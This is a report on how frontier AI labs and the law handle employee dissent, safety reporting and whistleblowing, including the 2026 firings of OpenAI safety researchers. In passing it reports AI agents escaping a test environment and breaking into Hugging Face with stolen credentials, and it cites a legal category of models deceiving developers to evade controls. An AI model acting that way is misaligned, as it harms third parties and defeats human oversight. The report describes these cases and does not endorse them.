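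A wider group can comment on Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to ask for internal feedback on weaknesses and gaps in each report. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and deployment. They must then promptly share the report, their decision and the feedback with the board and the company's trust.

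Minority views should therefore reach people who can challenge the chief executive, but usually only after the decision. The exception is when the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic's models adding little to the risk other companies already create, because the board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. The policy doesn't promise critics a reply, and it doesn't specify whether directors see the comments in full or in a summary, which could leave out the sharpest ones.

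The July version also narrowed the group that sees fully unredacted reports. Anthropic had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises them to at least 200 employees, partly because of the company's growth. Two hundred is less than 4% of a staff of 5,300. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions, so they can still criticize most of the argument, but perhaps not the part that depends on the most sensitive evidence.

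OpenAI's equivalent is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, the group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and can reject its advice, though the board can reverse their decision. The company documents the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the framework gives outvoted members no clear right to a separate opinion. The group also can't help with cases it doesn't hear about. By Mira Murati's account, a new model would have skipped OpenAI's deployment safety board if she hadn't checked with the general counsel.

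Google DeepMind relies on senior councils, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, a governance body must approve the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. These councils' job is to approve or reject a case that others bring them rather than search for flaws in it, so an evaluator's doubts still have to be included in the case for a council to consider them.

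Few safety nonprofits have published anything comparable. A standing committee of critics would be excessive for an organization of fifteen people. A rule like Open Philanthropy's, which requires every grant write-up to include the best argument against the grant, is probably enough.

None of the labs' arrangements gives an ordinary employee the NRC's rights to start a review, propose a panel member, get a written answer and appeal. In the NRC's busiest recent years, staff filed about one Differing Professional Opinion a year for every thousand employees. At that rate, Anthropic would receive about five a year.

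### When official dissent becomes a ritual

George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed escalating the Vietnam War. In 1968 James Thomson, a former White House aide, wrote that Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the house devil's advocate and regularly invited him to make his case. Ball felt he had done his duty, the others felt they had listened to the other side, and the escalation continued. Ball was sincere, but Nemeth's experiments suggest that even a sincere opinion loses force once listeners regard it as someone's role. Executives could likewise listen to a stress-testing team and then disregard it if they expect it to object to everything.

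Many people who used the NRC's procedures also felt that their views hadn't been fully considered. Only 32% of staff who had filed formal objections said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding, according to a survey reported in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). People who lose an argument often feel that way, so some of the other 68% may have had a fair hearing, but the procedures' reputation still matters. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, cites surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a Differing Professional Opinion.

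The best-known defense of the procedures is that staff should be able to state a disagreement formally and get an answer, even if this never alters a decision. Harrison interviewed senior managers, people who had filed objections and outside critics, and found wide agreement that the NRC should keep its procedures for this reason. This is a reasonable view of how to treat professionals, though it also suits managers who would rather not change their decisions.

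Harrison's more practical argument is stronger. An objection that should change a decision does so only if someone files it and the review reaches the right answer. If filing is unpleasant or seems pointless, the next person with a good objection may keep quiet. By that reasoning, a procedure that had never changed a decision would gradually stop receiving the most important objections. People who filed objections mostly complained to Harrison that the procedures were ineffective, while the officials who decided cases mostly complained that the procedures took too much work. So a lab that asks only its executives how to improve such a procedure will probably make it faster but no more convincing to the people who might use it.

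Harrison also warns against judging a procedure by the number of objections. The count may be low because managers settle disagreements early or because staff are afraid. A right that people seldom use can still help, since managers have a reason to take the first conversation seriously if they know an evaluator could demand a written answer from someone senior.

A lab could learn more by checking whether the predictions of people it overruled came true. If those critics keep turning out to be right, its executives are not really listening, however promptly and politely they reply.

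## Internal channels for reporting safety concerns and broken commitments

An evaluator who thinks a launch is unwise mainly needs someone to listen and respond. If the evaluator thinks the company has broken its own safety commitments, someone also has to investigate, preferably someone who wasn't involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published procedures for this, and since January 2026 California law has required the largest AI developers to have one.

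### A noncompliance report at Anthropic

Anthropic's website describes three main channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and a channel for reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Under the February 2026 version of the reporting policy, an evaluator who suspects that Anthropic released a model without an assessment the RSP requires can first ask about it informally. The question does not count as a report, and it lets the evaluator check whether the RSP required the assessment before accusing anyone. This step makes sense because many suspicions will turn out to be misreadings of a long document. However, a reassuring but wrong answer could end the matter without a report for anyone to follow up.

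An evaluator who still suspects a breach can report it by email or through an anonymous hotline. The Integrity and Compliance team triages the report, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer, or another leader the reporter names, investigates. The board receives quarterly updates, and the company must promptly notify it of any material risk that an investigation substantiates.

Anthropic first published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, described that version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic writes in its change log for the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that the February version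 added reporting channels and an informal route, and aligned the policy with that month's rewrite of the RSP. For someone nervous about reporting, the most valuable feature of the current version is probably the choice of investigator.

### A report at OpenAI

If the same evaluator worked at OpenAI, the process would depend on how the company classified the report, because the Raising Concerns Policy it issued in January treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently (OpenAI, 2026).

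OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, typically from compliance, employee relations or security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the reporter gets an update within 30 days of making the report. After some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

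OpenAI reviews safety concerns, but it states that these reviews are not formal investigations. The compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people are making, or made, the decision in question with enough information. They may conclude that it was a business or policy decision that involved the appropriate people, and take no further action. They may also take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review, but it promises to tell the person who reported the concern when the review is over.

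Checking whether a safety process was followed is a sensible job for a compliance team, which can find out whether a committee saw the test results even if it can't easily judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. Such checks would help in a case like the one Mira Murati described, in which a model was about to skip OpenAI's deployment safety board. They would do much less about a bad decision by well-informed executives.

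Broken commitments are hard to place in these categories. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts a breach of its AI policies as misconduct only if it was intentional. An evaluator who discovers that a required test never took place usually can't tell, without an investigation, whether someone skipped it on purpose. But breaking the law also counts as misconduct, and California now requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a well-advised reporter might be able to argue for an investigation without proving intent.

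The new policy is still better than its October 2024 predecessor, which referred concerns about business and policy decisions, including launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Those teams might well be the people the concern was about. But the 2024 policy also forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters, and the main text of the new policy does not repeat that ban. Instead, OpenAI assures staff that it cannot access metadata from its hotline, the Integrity Line, that would identify them.

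| | Anthropic: RSP noncompliance | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Suspected breaches of the RSP | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI policies | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Anonymity | Hotline | Integrity Line | Integrity Line |
| Who investigates | Responsible Scaling Officer or another leader the reporter names | Typically compliance, employee relations or security | Compliance and experts review it, without a formal investigation |
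| Conflicts of interest | Reporter can name another leader | Check before assigning the case | No specific check |
| Deadlines | Quarterly updates to the board | Acknowledgement targeted within 2 business days, update within 30 days | None |
| Board access | Quarterly, and promptly for substantiated material risks | Audit Committee, depending on seriousness | Safety and Security Committee, if compliance escalates |
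| External reporting | State law protects some reports to authorities | Allowed to authorities at any time, without telling OpenAI | Same as for misconduct |

### Outside assessments and the other labs

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the 2024 version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI had told AIWI that it began revising the policy before AIWI's comments arrived, so it is unclear how much they influenced the new version.

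AIWI's main remaining complaints were that people who report concerns have no right of appeal, and that outsiders can't tell how independent the compliance team is of the lawyers and executives. It also questioned whether the promise not to retaliate is enforceable where no statute applies, since US companies generally reserve the right to dismiss employees at will.

AIWI called Anthropic's policy "partial" because it covers only the RSP, leaving other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. But it credited Anthropic as the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, with internal and external reviews. AIWI would also like labs to publish figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. So far, AIWI has assessed companies' written policies, not how they handle actual reports.

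AIWI urges insiders to be careful, citing US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures in which 75% of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, as did 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two percentages describe different groups. If they described the same group, people who started internally would face (0.95/0.75)/(0.05/0.25), or about 6.3 times, the retaliation risk of those who didn't, but the real ratio could be quite different. Companies also can't easily retaliate against someone whose report they don't know about. Still, AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before reporting something serious is sound, particularly because the SEC's main anti-retaliation law doesn't protect people who report only internally.

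Much less is public about the other large labs. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies as of January 2026, according to AIWI. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in Transformer, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would be willing to publish theirs. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, also told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get these policies published, but he declined to name the company. Researchers choosing between job offers cannot tell whether an unpublished policy is good.

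### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

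Each of these companies must give certain employees a way to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the act or that its activities present a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses. The duty applies whether or not a company publishes its policy, so Google, Meta and xAI also need such a channel if they meet the thresholds.

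A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An evaluator who reports that a model gave usable weapon instructions could well be describing such a risk, but one who reports that a model encourages delusions in lonely users almost certainly would not be.

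The act gives special protections to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Courts deciding whether to order temporary relief must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

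#### The late amendments

An earlier draft also protected contractors. On September 11, 2025, less than three weeks before the governor signed the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that with contractors removed, third parties such as auditors and red-teamers would lose the protections. The amendments also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Journalist Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

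Removing contractors is the most serious of these changes for internal reporting, because labs increasingly use outsiders to test their models. METR's assessors at OpenAI, for example, are not OpenAI employees. OpenAI's own policy may protect them, since it covers anyone providing services to the company, and AIWI thought Anthropic's policy seemed to include evaluation organizations. But companies can change their own policies much more easily than they can change a law.

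Luskin (2025) objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the act also leaves out many of a lab's own employees, sets too high a threshold for harm, and doesn't spell out remedies such as back pay and damages. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and all employees, with no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

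The text of the act addresses some of these objections. Employees who aren't "covered" keep their rights under older California law to report violations of SB 53, and a large developer violates the act if it doesn't follow its own published framework. A salesperson who reports such a breach therefore has some protection, but SB 53 doesn't help one who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Covered employees need only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists, so they don't have to wait for a disaster or prove that one would have happened. Luskin lists three kinds of critical safety incident, all involving actual harm, but the act includes a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt.

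The objection about remedies is stronger. The act provides for attorney's fees and court orders and leaves other legal remedies available, but an employee deciding whether to risk their career would want to know what compensation to expect.

Business groups objected that the bill went too far. They told the committee that existing law already sets a clear standard by protecting people who report illegal acts, while researchers can reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. They were right about researchers, but the expert group advising the governor had pointed out that a company could release a model in clear violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 makes that illegal for large developers when the broken policy is the framework they publish under the act.

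#### Does OpenAI's policy meet the law?

AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to people who report concerns, quarterly reports to directors and notice to employees of their rights. The law requires OpenAI to do these things but not to describe them in this policy, so the omissions are not evidence of a violation. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may already do these things.

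A review may not be enough. The act requires updates on the developer's "investigation" of an anonymous report, which seems to assume that there is one. OpenAI describes a less formal response to safety concerns. An employee who anonymously reports a catastrophic danger could reasonably ask for more than confirmation that the right people took part in a review.

### When only a few people know

A hotline can hide a reporter's name and device, but the contents of the report may still reveal who they are. Suppose only three evaluators know that someone skipped a test, and one of them has already complained about it in a meeting. If that evaluator is four times as likely as either colleague to have filed the report, a manager can estimate the probability that they filed it as 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or about 67%. The manager could also be wrong and punish someone who didn't file the report.

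Leaving out details makes a reporter harder to identify, but it also makes the report harder to check. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. Its hotline helps by letting investigators send follow-up questions to anonymous reporters, though each answer may make the reporter easier to identify.

A bigger company gives people who report concerns more anonymity only if more people there know the reported fact. Labs restrict dangerous information to small groups, so an evaluator at a company of 5,000 may be as easy to identify as one at a company of fifty. At a nonprofit of fifteen people, almost any specific report will point to its author, so talking to a trusted board member or an outside lawyer may be safer than submitting an anonymous form.

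Labs could make it harder to guess who reported a problem. If 200 people can see which required tests are complete, any of them might have noticed a missing one. Regular spot checks would also help, because an investigator could use one to look into a reported problem without revealing that anyone had reported it.

### Concerns that break no rule

Anthropic's formal channel is for suspected breaches of the RSP. It is much less useful to someone who thinks the RSP is too weak, or that a new model poses a danger not anticipated in the RSP. That person can use the general forum, talk to a manager or write to the chief executive, but none of these guarantees an investigation.

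OpenAI invites a wider range of concerns, including emerging risks and gaps in its testing. But it also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well intentioned, soundly reasoned and "informed by meaningful debate". If it was, OpenAI tells them, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something went wrong. The advice is reasonable, but an evaluator three levels below the decision-maker usually can't tell how meaningful the debate was, and a nervous evaluator may take the advice as a hint to drop the subject.

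For concerns like these, a right to a written answer from someone senior would probably do more good than an investigation. The US nuclear regulator gives its staff such a right.

### Executives judging their own decisions

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer investigates complaints by default and also approves risk assessments together with the chief executive. A complaint about an inadequate assessment could therefore go to one of the two people who approved it.

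People reporting a concern can now name another leader, but that works best if they know which leaders were involved. Many recent hires won't know, and another executive may still have to investigate a close colleague or a boss. In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee said that anyone who distrusted the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei was the person responsible. Another participant pointed out that this would be awkward if the complaint was about her brother Dario. The employee replied that he would email a different director, and offered to suggest adding that option.

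At OpenAI, misconduct investigators check for conflicts of interest but must then settle the outcome with a manager. AIWI found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. SB 53 offers limited help. It excludes accused officers and directors when reports are shared each quarter but doesn't specify who should investigate them, so someone who reports to the chief executive could apparently still investigate the chief executive.

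The act may be more useful for getting information to directors, because it requires companies to share with them the reports themselves and the company's responses. A director who reads the original report can notice if management's account leaves out the worst part. But a report filed just after a quarterly meeting could wait almost three months, and the model may be on sale for most of that time. Labs would do better to send any credible complaint about a top executive directly to an independent director, who could hire outside investigators if necessary.

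### Commitments that change

Well before Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training, it had changed rules that employees might have reported it for breaking. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days after the three-month interval its RSP allowed. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The disclosure and the explanation were both reasonable. But under the new rule even a five-month gap would not be a violation, although an employee could have correctly reported the three-day delay under the old one.

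A more consequential change followed on May 14, 2025, when Anthropic revised the RSP so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. An employee who doubted that the company could stop such insiders might have had a breach to report under the old wording, but not under the new one.

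Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July 8, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. A revision can strengthen oversight rather than weaken commitments. The April 29 version, for example, gave Anthropic's trust the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But five versions in under five months make it hard for staff to know which rules applied when, especially if they joined partway through.

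SB 53 lets developers weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic complies with the act through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, while the RSP "remains our voluntary safety policy". Breaking the RSP is therefore not automatically illegal, and the law doesn't automatically protect an employee who reports a breach. It might protect them if the breach also violated the compliance framework, created a catastrophic danger or made the company's public statements about managing such risks misleading.

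A lab could keep revisions to its commitments from undermining reports by judging each report against the version in force when the events happened. It could also require board approval for any change to a commitment that is the subject of an open report. The company could still correct a bad policy under either rule, but it would first have to respond to the employee who noticed the breach.

### Posting in Slack instead

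In the same 2024 discussion, the Anthropic employee described how he would make a noncompliance report. He had to search the company's internal links to find the policy, then added alternative names so that others could find it more easily. The two-page policy pointed to an outside reporting platform that people could use from a personal device or after leaving the company. A random password would let him return to read replies and add information.

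But he also wrote that in practice he would just post in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate. People occasionally did this to check small concerns, and he was very confident that the company would welcome more serious ones too.

Slack may well be the best choice for the evaluator with a failed test five days before a launch. Colleagues can check the result there within minutes. The only response time under five days in either company's policy is OpenAI's two-day target for acknowledging misconduct reports. The employee's confidence is also good evidence that at least some staff thought they could raise problems openly.

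However, people who have seen such posts go well are less likely to need a hotline than those who haven't. Most of Anthropic's current staff joined after that discussion, and a recent hire may not know how thousands of colleagues would react to a grave accusation. In a busy channel, people may also stay silent because they expect someone else to speak up, which is known as the voice bystander effect. A lab could have its compliance team log any Slack post about a serious suspected breach as a formal report, unless the author objects, so that the author doesn't have to repeat the concern on a form.

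## Confidentiality, dismissals and fear of retaliation

A Slack post about a skipped test normally stays inside the company. But sometimes the person who could make sense of the test works at another organization, such as METR, or is a colleague without clearance to see it. An evaluator who wants that person's help has to weigh candor against a duty to keep secrets.

Labs have good reasons for secrecy. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without the company's safeguards. Details of the architecture would help competitors, and logs from tests of a model's weapons knowledge may contain dangerous instructions. But each restriction reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake.

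Suppose a risk report has a serious flaw, and each reader has a 10% chance of spotting and reporting it and a 0.1% chance of leaking the report. If readers act independently, ten of them have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of catching the flaw and about a 1% chance of leaking the report. With fifty readers, those chances rise to about 99% and 5%. Adding another 150 readers hardly improves the chance of catching the flaw but raises the chance of a leak to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and some flaws are visible only to one or two specialists. Still, a lab can probably get most of the benefit of scrutiny from a few dozen well-chosen readers, and would lose much of that benefit with only five.

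### When a safety disclosure is also a security breach

Suppose an evaluator shows an outside assessor the log of a failed test. The safety team will see this as cooperation, but the security team will see it as a breach if the log also reveals how the company trained the model. Both teams can be right, and a fair judgment depends on what the log contained, who received it, and whether someone with the authority to do so had approved sharing it.

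OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after a dispute over confidentiality. The details come from Aschenbrenner himself, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had asked three outside researchers for feedback on a brainstorming document about safety, after removing what he thought was sensitive, and the company objected to something he had left in. He also said he had complained to directors about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to the dismissal.

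Two months later, current and former employees of AI companies proposed a rule for such cases in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists their four principles. One would let staff raise risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets. Under another, companies would not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed. It is hard to decide when they have failed, because an employee who reported a danger and saw nothing change will think the process failed, while the executives who considered the report and disagreed will think it worked.

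### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

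The secrecy clause did additional harm. If former employees may not criticize a company or reveal that they promised not to, neither outsiders nor current staff can tell whether former employees' silence means they were satisfied. Current staff also lose the people best placed to warn them.

Vox exposed the agreements that May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the equity provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over that equity. Within days, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, released most former employees from them, and promised not to cancel vested equity. The next month, it said former employees could sell their shares on the same terms as current staff. This removed a less obvious way to pressure former employees,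 because shares in a private company are worth little to someone who isn't allowed to sell them.

Anthropic had non-disparagement agreements too. In mid-2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in an online discussion that the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had, however, included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1. According to McCandlish, people who had signed could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns.

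McCandlish also wrote that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden disclosure. The company then clarified that it wasn't denying having used confidential agreements, and the former employee said the company had released him completely. Severance pay is usually a few weeks' or months' salary that the person hasn't yet earned, so refusing to sign at Anthropic cost far less than at OpenAI. But commenters pointed out that Anthropic publicly acknowledged its agreements only after an outsider drew attention to them.

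### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate one of the company's worst incidents. Events unfolded as follows:

- In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, as described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
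- In late August METR published a detailed report on the incident. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, six days of access, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.
- On September 12 Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like that of employees.
- On October 1 The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the allegation that the three had given confidential information to an outside safety organization.
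- On October 7, by OpenAI's account, a research leader sent staff a memo saying that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.
- On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave an individual account on X.
- On October 9 OpenAI replied publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".
- On October 29 twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions, due by November 13.

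#### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three fired safety team members of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and breaking the trust its work requires (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9, the company added that it had acted after a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

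OpenAI gave NPR slightly more detail for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), saying that the three fired employees had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had an ordinary security reason to care where it went, whatever the motives of the people who shared it.

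#### The researchers' accounts

The three researchers described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing.

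Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow their reasoning well enough to catch bad behavior. He recalled being told in his exit call that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their October 8 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni had coordinated this work with directors and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

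Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove the access, but the department didn't. Because her inbox mixed the executive's mail with her own, she says, she later opened a sensitive message by accident, and she told the executive within minutes. In her account, no outsiders were involved.

In the letter, the three also denied being the source for an article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They had heard a rumor that they shared a memo meant for the board, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

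#### What is in dispute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, or that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. The two sides disagree about what the rules allowed and why OpenAI fired them.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | What OpenAI hasn't disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | Yes, clear policies, more than once | They followed the working norms of the time | Which policies, and the findings of its investigation |
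| Did they give outsiders confidential information? | They mishandled sensitive information | They never did | What information, and who received it |
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | A breach of trust | As a pretext, because they were outspoken about safety or worked with outsiders | Whether it kept other people who had done the same |

OpenAI's policies could have been clear in general but unclear in this case. The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its rules in real time. A general ban on sharing secrets doesn't specify which secrets an invited investigator may see. Balesni's managers could presumably confirm or deny that he checked with them, and their answer would settle more than either side's general statements about trust.

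Later in October, a report emerged that OpenAI had fired the three after inspecting their personal phones and seeing that Signal, a messaging app, was set to delete their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood at the time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). An investigator could reasonably find this suspicious, but many people who work on sensitive subjects delete messages as a precaution, and OpenAI had itself let Redwood examine records of the Hugging Face incident. Automatic deletion also deprives both sides of the best evidence of whether a conversation contained a leak or was harmless.

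OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for saying so little, including the risk of a lawsuit and the sensitivity of the information. It could still tell the three which rules they broke and when, without publishing anything secret. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with specific concerns.

Critics emphasize the timing. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) contrasts the dismissals with Altman's promise of access less than three weeks earlier. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. However, METR is part of the pilot OpenAI announced in November, which is some evidence that the company wasn't trying to get rid of outside scrutiny. But a company can welcome official assessors and still punish staff unfairly for informal contact with them.

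The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They wrote, citing The New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

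### The January dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for its products and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, write that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that people still at the company will draw their own conclusions.

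The dismissal came only a few weeks after the objections, but that timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Objecting to risky launches is part of a safety executive's job, so a dismissal for any reason would probably follow a recent objection. OpenAI's treatment of people accused of similar conduct who had not opposed a launch would be better evidence.

### Which disclosures the law protects

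A US employee's legal protection depends heavily on who receives the information. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, wrote after the October dismissals that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three. Nolan also concluded that, on what was known in early October, the three probably wouldn't qualify as whistleblowers.

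A good argument for the distinction is that an official who receives a secret usually has legal duties to protect it, while an employee could choose any private group, including a careless one. But few officials could interpret the log of an AI safety test as well as a METR researcher. If the company has asked METR to investigate, an employee who helps METR shouldn't need whistleblower protection, but does need written permission stating what METR may see.

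Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has let people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who suspects something illegal but is unsure what they may reveal can therefore start with a lawyer.

Employees have less protection when they report a danger that isn't illegal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. California's SB 53 goes a little further, but only for catastrophic risks and mainly for safety staff. British law, which covers many Google DeepMind employees, protects some reports of danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. It can also protect disclosures to the press, under much stricter conditions.

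#### Federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would not need to identify a broken law. The bill would also prevent companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

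In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The proposed amendment may not be included in the final bill, and none of these protections has become law.

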